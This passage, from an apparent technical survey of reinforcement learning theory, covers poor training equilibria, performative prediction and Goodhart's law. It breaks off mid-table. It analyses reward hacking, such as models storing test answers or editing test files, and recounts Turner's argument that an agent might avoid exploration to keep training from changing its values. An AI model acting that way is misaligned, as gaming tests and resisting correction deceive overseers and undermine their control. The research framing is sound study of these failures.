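In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues study agents that share a reward and learn by gradient updates. They prove that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any change by one player makes the outcome worse, is a local optimum for this kind of learning. But a local optimum is not always a Nash equilibrium, because gradient updates respond only to small changes, and a player might still gain from a large one.

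In one game, the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky branch. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two moves, and they receive 10 if the moves match and −10 if they don't. If the second agent would pick each move between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, the first agent does at least as well on the safe branch. Once the first agent always goes there, the second agent's choices on the risky branch no longer affect the reward, so no update improves them, and the pair keeps receiving 5 when it could receive 10.

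Training several agents at once also makes equilibria harder to interpret. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can treat the other agents as part of its environment only while they are not learning. A policy that is an equilibrium against opponents with fixed policies may stop being one when those opponents start learning.

### When the reward depends on the policy

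The derivation of REINFORCE assumes that the reward for an output doesn't depend on how likely the model was to produce it. A game adapted from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in philosophical decision theory, breaks this assumption. An agent faces a closed box and an open box, and can take either the closed box or both. The open box always contains 1. A predictor who knows the agent's policy puts 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

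Taking only the closed box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 1. The value of the whole policy is

V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

The optimal policy is p = 1, worth 10. But taking both boxes pays 1 more than taking one at every value of p, and the updates compare the two actions at the current p. Under the softmax rule, each averaged step changes the log-odds of taking one box by −2ηp(1 − p), which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. With η = 1, a single step has these effects:

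| p before | Average pay for one box | Average pay for both | Policy value before | p after | Policy value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 8.9 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.08 | 1.8 |

Every step favours the better-paid action, and every step makes the agent poorer. Training drives p towards 0, where the policy is worth 1.

Raising p makes the agent take the action that pays 1 less more often, which contributes −1 to the slope of V, and makes the predictor fill the box more often, which contributes +10. The true slope is therefore 9, but the policy-gradient formula differentiates only the action probabilities and treats the reward for each action as fixed, so it gives a slope of −1. Always taking one box is still an equilibrium under this rule, because an agent that never takes both boxes generates no data about doing so. However,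 this equilibrium is unstable, because any small probability of taking both boxes grows.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give self-driving cars as a realistic example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Suppose that in a trial, a car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day it is. The results may favour careful driving. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and careful driving works less well than it did in the trial. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly like this, because most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does and not to its policy.

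Their main theorem concerns value-based learners such as Q-learning. Write q_π(a | s) for the expected return from taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The policy is strongly ratifiable if

π(a | s) > 0 only for actions a that maximise q_π(a | s)

so that every action it takes is a best action given that it has this very policy. Suppose a learner's value estimates become accurate for any policy it converges to, and in the end it takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If its policy converges, the theorem shows that the limit is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The reasoning is short. If the limit policy took an inferior action, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would move away. In the box game, always taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy, so no such learner can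 converge to the optimum.

A weaker condition holds for learners that may stop trying some actions. The actions they still take must all be equally good, but the untried ones can be better. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including always taking one box. In this game, a learner that stopped exploring early could end up with more money than one that explored forever. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work, but the softmax calculation gives the same result in this game.

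A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but learners may never reach one. Bell and colleagues construct a Repellor Problem with three actions, where the only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action a third of the time. When a learner's policy is close to this one, the average update pushes it away. They prove that a standard learner whose randomness slowly decreases almost surely fails to converge to any policy.

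In other games, the equilibrium policy is optimal. In one, the agent hides in one of two cities from a pursuer who knows its policy, and being found in the first city is less harmful than being found in the second. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose the first city two-thirds of the time. This policy is also optimal, and learners reached it reliably if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

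### Stability and optimality in prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, make the same distinction for models whose predictions change what they predict. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of prediction error. A performatively optimal model satisfies

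θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

and a performatively stable model satisfies

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Changing θ in the formula for θ_PO changes both the predictions and the data. The formula for θ_PS instead holds the data fixed as those the stable model produces. No other model fits those data better, so retraining the stable model on them returns the same model.

Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, when a signal points to heads, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The same formulas apply to tails when the signal points to tails. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It forecasts heads at 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It forecasts 83 per cent, but the coin lands heads only 77 per cent of the time. The optimal model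 is overconfident, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its more extreme forecast makes the coin more predictable.

In the box game, the stable policy is to take both boxes. This policy earns the most when the chance of a full box is held fixed at the level the policy itself causes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes stability, intuitively, as optimality that the model's own data cannot refute. An engineer with data only from an agent that always takes both boxes would see that the closed box is always empty and conclude that the agent is right to take the extra 1.

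Performative stability is a stronger condition than U(θ) = 0. It requires that no other model do better on the current data, while an equilibrium only requires the average update to be zero. Under the softmax rule, always taking one box is an equilibrium but is not performatively stable, because taking both would earn 11 with the box still full.

How close stable models are to optimal ones depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond only weakly to the model. Strong convexity also helps to keep stable models close to optimal ones. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case where this risk is not convex and methods that look for stable models converge to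 a model that maximises it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) nonetheless gives reasons to aim for stability, which is easier to certify and often requires only retraining. The training objective of a large policy network is not strongly convex, so the theorem does not guarantee that a settled policy is nearly optimal.

### Poor equilibria in ordinary environments

Poor equilibria also occur in environments that don't respond to the policy the way a predictor does. Langosco and colleagues show that they can arise even with full exploration and a flexible policy if the agent sees only part of the state. They trace the problem to the agent's own past actions, which determine how likely each hidden state is. Earlier work had attributed poor equilibria to insufficient exploration.

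A small game shows how this can happen. An agent chooses A or B twice, seeing the same screen both times and remembering nothing. The reward is 2 for two As, 1 for two Bs and 0 for one of each. If the agent chooses A with probability p at each step, its expected return is 2p² + (1 − p)², which has a slope of 6p − 2. A policy that starts above p = 1/3 therefore moves towards always choosing A, which returns 2, while one that starts below 1/3 moves towards always choosing B, which returns 1. At p = 0.2 the agent explores often, trying A in 36 per cent of episodes, but when it chooses A at one step it will probably choose B at the other.

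If the agent remembers its first move, it can learn separately to follow A with A and B with B. Starting with A then gives a reward of 2 and starting with B gives 1, so training moves away from B. The memory helps training even though the optimal policy, always A, doesn't need it. Langosco and colleagues prove a result of this kind. In their experiments, policies with too little memory tended to use the environment as extra memory, and adding noise to the parameters helped policies escape poor equilibria. A language model's input includes the tokens it has already written, so it has this kind of memory within a single response.

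Another cause lies in the training software. When later rewards count for less, the correct policy gradient discounts the rewards that follow each action and also multiplies the update for the action at step t by γ^t. Most implementations omit the γ^t factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting average update need not be the gradient of any function.

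In the most striking example, one parameter sets the probability p of action a₁ in every state. In the first state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives −1. In the second, a₁ gives −2 and a₂ gives 2, but a₁ leads to a later reward of 100 and a₂ to one of −100. With γ = 0, the update credits each action only with its immediate reward. The correct discounted gradient would also give the second state a weight of zero, so p would rise. The update omits this weight, so the two states contribute 2p(1 − p) and −4p(1 − p), their sum is always negative, and p falls towards 0. The total return approaches −99, the worst that any policy can get, although always choosing a₁ would give 99.

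A revision of October 2026 clarifies that this worst policy is a limit. The parameter decreases without bound as the policy approaches it, so training never reaches a finite fixed point. Nota and Thomas use γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in long tasks. All eight algorithms they reviewed in a popular software library omit the factor. These methods still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reason an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that slowly raising γ during training leads to a locally optimal policy under certain conditions. The problem disappears when γ = 1 or when an episode has only one step, which covers a coding model that gets one score for a whole program.

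A network's limited capacity can also stabilise a poor policy. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that chooses between branches S and E and whose network must represent three features in two dimensions. Branch S never requires features 1 and 2 together, so the best representation for an agent that always chooses S stores them in the same direction. Branch E sometimes requires both at once. With this representation, S earns 0 and E earns −0.5, so the updates favour S. If the agent switched to E and the network adapted, E would earn 0.5.

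Always S and always E are both stable policies here, with an unstable equilibrium at a probability of E somewhere between 38 and 62 per cent. The starting policy determines which of the two the agent reaches. An agent moving towards S can improve throughout training as its representation adapts, so a rising reward curve doesn't show that it is heading for the better policy. The agent can still get stuck choosing mostly S even if it must choose E with some small fixed probability, because errors on E still carry too little weight in the fitting.

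Shi and colleagues prove that replay, which mixes stored data about neglected actions into training, removes the trap if these actions keep enough weight. When they trained neural networks with PPO from different starting preferences, the agents learned to rank the two branches in opposite orders. Wider access to neglected states also improved returns, but some of the gain remained when the researchers froze the part of the network that forms the representation. Some of the benefit of better data therefore must not depend on changing the representation, and the size of the trap's effect in larger systems remains unclear.

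### Staying put by not exploring

Turner argues that a capable agent could hold itself at an equilibrium. Suppose past training gave an agent a reward of 1 for reaching raspberries, and the agent now faces a maze with a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can predict that reaching the blueberry would update it towards seeking blueberries, so it would reach fewer raspberries later. An agent that cares about raspberries would therefore stay out of the maze. The training data would contain no blueberries, so no update would favour them.

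Part of this argument holds even for an agent without foresight. Under the softmax rule, an agent that enters the maze one time in a million hardly changes. With η = 1, one averaged step raises the logit for entering by only about 0.0001, despite the huge reward. But that equilibrium is unstable, because each visit makes another more likely. An agent that deliberately kept the probability of entering at exactly zero would never visit the maze and could keep that policy indefinitely.

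Critics reply that an agent able to predict the effects of its updates could also predict the reward of 100. A learner that plans with a model of its environment would then take the blueberry. One critic expected EfficientZero, a program that learns such a model and plans with it, to do so, though this was a forecast, not an experimental result. A defender of Turner's argument answered that predicting a reward differs from valuing it, because such an agent would judge plans by a learned value function shaped by its history with raspberries. The critic responded that efficient planners train their value function on the model's own predictions, so a predicted reward of 100 would soon raise the value of entering the maze.

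The dispute depends on whether the agent is designed to use predicted reward in making choices. The critics have the better case for a program whose code compares plans by adding up predicted rewards. A language model trained by policy gradients has no such code, so the reply would require evidence that the model had learned to plan for reward. Turner's scenario also requires evidence that the model forecasts its own updates and acts to prevent them. He offers this scenario only as a sufficient condition for training to miss the highest reward, and he expects advanced systems to care about reward to some extent.

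### Do language models reach an equilibrium?

Engineers choose when to stop training a language model, so the final policy may be far from any equilibrium. Some studies of reasoning models do report that training stalls, often as entropy falls. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, and is zero when one output is certain. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training to a very low level. It finds that more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

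According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues (2025) showed that updates to outputs with both high probability and high advantage lower the entropy. The softmax rule has the same effect when it rewards what the model already does, but rewarding something rare raises the entropy and widens the model's behaviour. If a model passes 80 per cent of the time, one averaged step with η = 1 raises this to 85 per cent and lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.43. If it passes 20 per cent of the time, the same step raises the pass rate to 26 per cent and the entropy from 0.50 to 0.57.

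The narrowing can lead to more narrowing, because a model that samples fewer alternatives gets fewer chances to reinforce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, calls this "a feedback loop whose fixed point is collapse". In one run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) explains how updates can fade. GRPO samples a group of g answers to each request and compares them with one another. If the model passes with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, which approaches zero when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. With groups of eight and a pass rate of 8.3 per cent, half of the groups contain no passing answer and provide no signal. The policy then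 stagnates, but weight decay, a routine shrinking of the parameters, and momentum from earlier updates can continue to erode the model's abilities. Such a model is not strictly at an equilibrium, since the training procedure still changes it even when the rewards do not.

Low entropy alone doesn't show that training has gone wrong. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, says that policy convergence and entropy collapse "are not the same event". A policy should become less random as it gains confidence in useful behaviour. The method diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling while the reward is flat. It then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse, strengthens the entropy bonus, lowers the learning rate and trains until the reward reaches a new plateau. This remedy makes sense only if the old plateau depended on the training settings.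 *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that training on accuracy alone reduces exploration and may end in a local optimum.

Larger studies fit curves to the pass rate as training uses more computing power. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

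Here C is the amount of computing, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the amount of computing that yields half of the total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 40 per cent, A is 70 per cent and B is 1. The model reaches 55 per cent at C_mid and 67 per cent after nine times as much computing, but never reaches 70. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the study behind this curve used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It treats the ceiling as something engineers can raise, for example by using a larger model, so A is not the highest reward that any policy could earn.

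*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the reward usually reaches such a ceiling only late in training, far beyond the point where most runs with limited computing stop. Over the range that researchers usually observe, a curve that levels off and a simpler one, in which each doubling of computing adds the same amount to the reward, both explain more than 99 per cent of the variation on average. A good fit over that range therefore can't show that the model is near an equilibrium, and a model that was still improving when its engineers stopped training was not at one.

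A model whose training stops early depends heavily on its starting point. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. It concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in their base models, and that training loses some paths. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a pass@256 of 99 per cent on that problem. If training cuts the success rate to 0.001 per cent, pass@256 falls to 0.3 per cent, though pass@1 across all problems can still rise if the model improves on others.

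This limit does not apply to all reinforcement learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Because the teacher supplied new reasoning patterns, the result is compatible with the view that ordinary training mostly reweights what the model already does.

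The starting model also matters when training reaches an equilibrium. Any mixture of the general sorting program and the stored-answer one has U(θ) = 0, because neither has an advantage over the other. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that on-policy training tends towards the solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end arbitrarily far away. In the sorting example, the solution closest to the base model keeps the original three-to-one ratio between the two programs, but the plain softmax rule widens the stored-answer program's lead until the model stops failing.

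## Goodhart's law for an ideal optimiser

When several programs earn the same reward, the starting policy and the training rule determine which one a model ends up writing. A proxy can also give the wrong program a higher reward than the right one. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

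Much of the theory assumes an ideal optimiser, which always finds the option that scores best on the proxy for a given amount of optimisation pressure. This assumption separates the effects of a flawed proxy from those of imperfect training. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the optimiser favours options with high proxy scores. Researchers can measure it by the minimum score they accept, by the number of samples from which they keep the best, or by how weak a penalty they subtract from the proxy before maximising it. A result about one measure may not hold for another.

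### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who wants a high value of some goal but can act only on a metric. It distinguishes four variants of the law.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting for a noisy metric also selects for the noise. The applicant with the highest score on a hiring test is probably good, but probably also got lucky.

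In extremal Goodhart, selecting on the metric leads to cases where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the damage at its highest readings is worse than one would predict from its ordinary readings.

Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Good grades usually indicate learning, but if a teacher raises grades by altering the records, students learn nothing more and the grades become useless as evidence of learning.

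Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

The variants often occur together. Among programs that people write in good faith, passing the tests is strong evidence that a program works. A search through all possible programs also finds ones that simply store the expected answers, and for these the evidence fails. This is the extremal variant. If a model edits the test file, it intervenes on the metric itself, which is the causal variant.

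### Selecting for noise

For the regressional case, suppose each option has a true value G and an error X, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score is M = G + X. G and X contribute equally to a high score on average, so an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

Optimising still helps despite this disappointment, because options with higher scores are worth more on average. Options that score 8, for example, are worth 4 on average. But higher scores are much harder to find. About one option in 430 scores at least 4, and about one in 130 million scores at least 8.

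Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and true value are independent. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives one half of m, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes the fraction positive. They call this outcome benign because the true value keeps rising, even though the correlation between score and true value among the selected options falls to zero. The correlation falls because the selected options all have nearly the same score, so differences in score explain little of the variation in true value.

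Without this assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it equals −0.25, and options that score 8 have an average true value of −2. The errors here are normally distributed, but they are large and tend to be highest for the worst options.

### Errors with heavy tails

A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values are extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

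e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

so the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential. With light-tailed errors, a very high score usually requires a good option as well as a lucky error. With heavy-tailed errors, the likeliest explanation of a very high score is one enormous error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the selection of options that score above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average for all options as the threshold rises. Suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³. Options that score above 10 then have an average true value of about 0.3, and those above 100 only about 0.03. Selection helps at first,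 since the average without it is 0, but extreme selection loses almost all of the gain. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

According to the summary of the results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes less useful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

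If the error depends on the true value, selecting for a high proxy can give a worse outcome than not selecting at all. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example where the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options. In one version, the average true value of options whose proxy exceeds a threshold m is about 1/m², or 0.01 at m = 10. They call this strong Goodhart because the average true value falls to its minimum as m grows. In their example it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

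### What a KL penalty can prevent

Language-model training often includes a KL penalty in the hope that a policy close to the reference policy can't exploit errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a policy can still exploit them when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any target average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence of the reference policy.

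The construction makes very high rewards slightly more common. Suppose the reference policy earns a reward above x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. We choose a threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to 10/t, and scale down the other probabilities so that they all sum to 1.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
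| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, except that one output in 100,000 receives an enormous reward. If those rewards are due to errors, the designers get essentially no benefit.

The formula for the regularised optimum also fails here, because a heavy tail makes its normalising constant Z infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, since every policy has another that scores higher.

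For light-tailed rewards, a bound on the KL divergence limits the average reward. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value at the regularised optimum grows without limit as β, the weight on the KL penalty, shrinks to zero.

It is important here that the error is independent of the true value, because being unbiased is not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the true value is normal with variance 1, and only options with a true value between −1 and 1 have any error, which is light-tailed and averages zero. The highest scores still come almost entirely from options with errors, so extreme selection finds options worth at most 1.

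Strictly speaking, the errors of a real reward model cannot be heavy-tailed, because it accepts only texts of limited length and so has a finite number of inputs and bounded rewards. But its rewards could still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked approximately normal. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one they found in 1 per cent of outputs would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35.

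This suggests that today's reward models have light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. A KL penalty may still not be enough, since other researchers have measured falls in true reward when optimising similar models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality causes these falls. They also caution that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so which policy a real run finds depends on how training proceeds. Limiting rewards to a fixed range would rule out their construction, but it can create a new flaw. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

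### Unhackable proxies

These results depend on statistical assumptions about the error. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask instead whether a proxy can be safe however the optimiser moves through the possible policies. Two reward functions, with expected returns J₁ and J₂, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

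J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and an improvement by one never makes things worse by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the proxy and the owner's reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

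The answer changes if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 60 per cent of the time, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time. The first policy scores higher on the second proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second policy, by 1.5 to 0.6.

The impossibility theorem generalises this to any policy set that contains an open set, which roughly means that around some policy, every sufficiently small change of the action probabilities stays inside the set. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some direction increases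 one and decreases the other, and an open set contains policies that differ in that direction.

The set of all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, contains an open set. So do the set of policies whose proxy return is within a fixed distance of the best possible and the set of nearly deterministic policies, which almost always choose the same action in a given state. Restricting the optimiser to either of these smaller sets therefore doesn't help. Restricting it to a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, does help, because every reward function then forms an unhackable pair with at least one other that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

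*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this last result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. For example, if the only policies are to clean a single room never, half the time or always, any reward that distinguishes them ranks them in that order or in reverse. The paper also extends the impossibility theorem to planning with a learned model of the environment, where the model can rank two policies in the opposite order to reality. In that setting, even a finite policy set doesn't guarantee a safe alternative.

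The tabular softmax policies of the earlier sections contain an open set, so the theorem covers them. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to respond to, so its policies probably don't contain an open set. For infinite sets that don't, Skalse and colleagues give only examples, one that allows an unhackable pair and one that doesn't.

They also concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a disagreement between proxy and true reward even if no optimiser would come across it. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward undervalues that outcome. The theorem shows that almost any proxy could mislead an optimiser, but it gives little indication of how often this will happen.

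### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject unhackability as unrealistic and begin with the idea that designers choose a proxy that tracks their goal under some normal behaviour. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

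In a traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. In training, the self-driving cars learned a policy of blocking the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves quickly while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

In the sorting example, the reference policy is the model that writes 5 per cent general and 15 per cent stored-answer programs, and passing the tests has a correlation of 0.46 with working. Always writing the stored-answer program is optimal for the proxy but never works, so it counts as reward hacking. With a very weak KL penalty, the regularised optimum keeps the three-to-one ratio of stored-answer to general programs, so 25 per cent of its programs work. This is better than the reference policy's 5 per cent, so it is not reward hacking by the definition,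 even though three quarters of the programs are stored-answer programs. The definition covers only optimisation that does harm, so it can miss a model that games its tests.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let Δ_proxy and Δ_true be the improvements over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

Δ_true ≥ (1/r) · [Δ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

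Here χ² is a divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a single choice, it equals the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y), minus 1. It penalises outputs that are rare under π_ref much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but χ² is about 100 million.

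Occupancy also matters when a task has many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy catches this change where a penalty on action probabilities does not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

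The experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues used ordinary training, not exact optimisation. The table gives median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
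| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain on all four tasks, although the gain in the pandemic simulation was only a small part of what was possible. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward on each task, which designers usually can't observe.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same definition into a worst-case problem. Their method considers every reward function with the assumed correlation, finds the one under which the policy does worst, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under it. They solve for this worst case exactly, which gives the bound

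Δ_true ≥ r · Δ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Δ_proxy²)

In the sorting example, the regularised optimum has Δ_proxy = 2 and χ² = 4. The older bound guarantees that at least 15.6 per cent of its programs work, while the new bound guarantees at least 25 per cent, which is the actual share.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. Some advantage is unsurprising, because their method optimises worst-case return. They also report higher average reward and lower variance over a large range of correlations. The designer still has to supply a value for r, and the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be in states that the reference policy never visits.

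### Policies as points, rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why true reward often rises before it falls. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of numbers treated as the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid, with deterministic policies at the corners.

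Expected return is the sum of each reward times the matching coordinate, so a reward function is a direction in this space along which return increases at a constant rate. An optimal policy is a point of the polytope that lies farthest in that direction. After removing any part of the rewards that can't affect comparisons between policies, the angle between the true and proxy directions measures how different they are. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards give the same ranking of all policies.

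For a single choice among three programs, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose the proxy includes a small bonus for speed, so it gives 1.0 to the stored-answer program, 0.9 to the general program and 0 to a failing one. The true reward is 1 for the general program and 0 for the other two. The angle between the two rewards is about 65 degrees.

If an optimiser starts in the middle of the triangle, with each program at 33 per cent, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, both passing programs at first become more common at the expense of the failing one. When the failing program reaches zero, the general program is at 47 per cent and the stored-answer program at 53 per cent. The optimiser has then reached an edge of the triangle, where it can raise the proxy further only by replacing general programs with stored answers. It moves along the edge to the corner where the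 general program has disappeared. The proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.63 to 0.95 to 1, while the true reward rises from 0.33 to 0.47 and then falls to 0.

The same thing happens in larger polytopes, with more turns. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees and the path starts in the interior, the first stretch always raises both. Each time the path meets a new face it bends, and the true reward may start to fall. The proxy rises less steeply on each successive stretch because the path points further away from the proxy's direction. This makes drops in the true reward more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

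A drop isn't inevitable. If the speed bonus favoured the general program instead, swapping the proxy rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the angle would be 55 degrees and the path would turn towards the general program. A small change in the proxy can therefore move the endpoint from the best corner to one of the worst.

### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common drops are in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward.

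They set the pressure by adding an entropy bonus with weight α to the proxy and finding the optimal policy for the total. The pressure is λ = e^(−α), which approaches 1 as the bonus disappears. They also tried a second method, in which a policy favours actions with high optimal values more strongly as α falls. In the triangle, the first method gives these optima:

| α | Pressure λ | General program | Stored answers | Failing program |
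|---|---|---|---|---|
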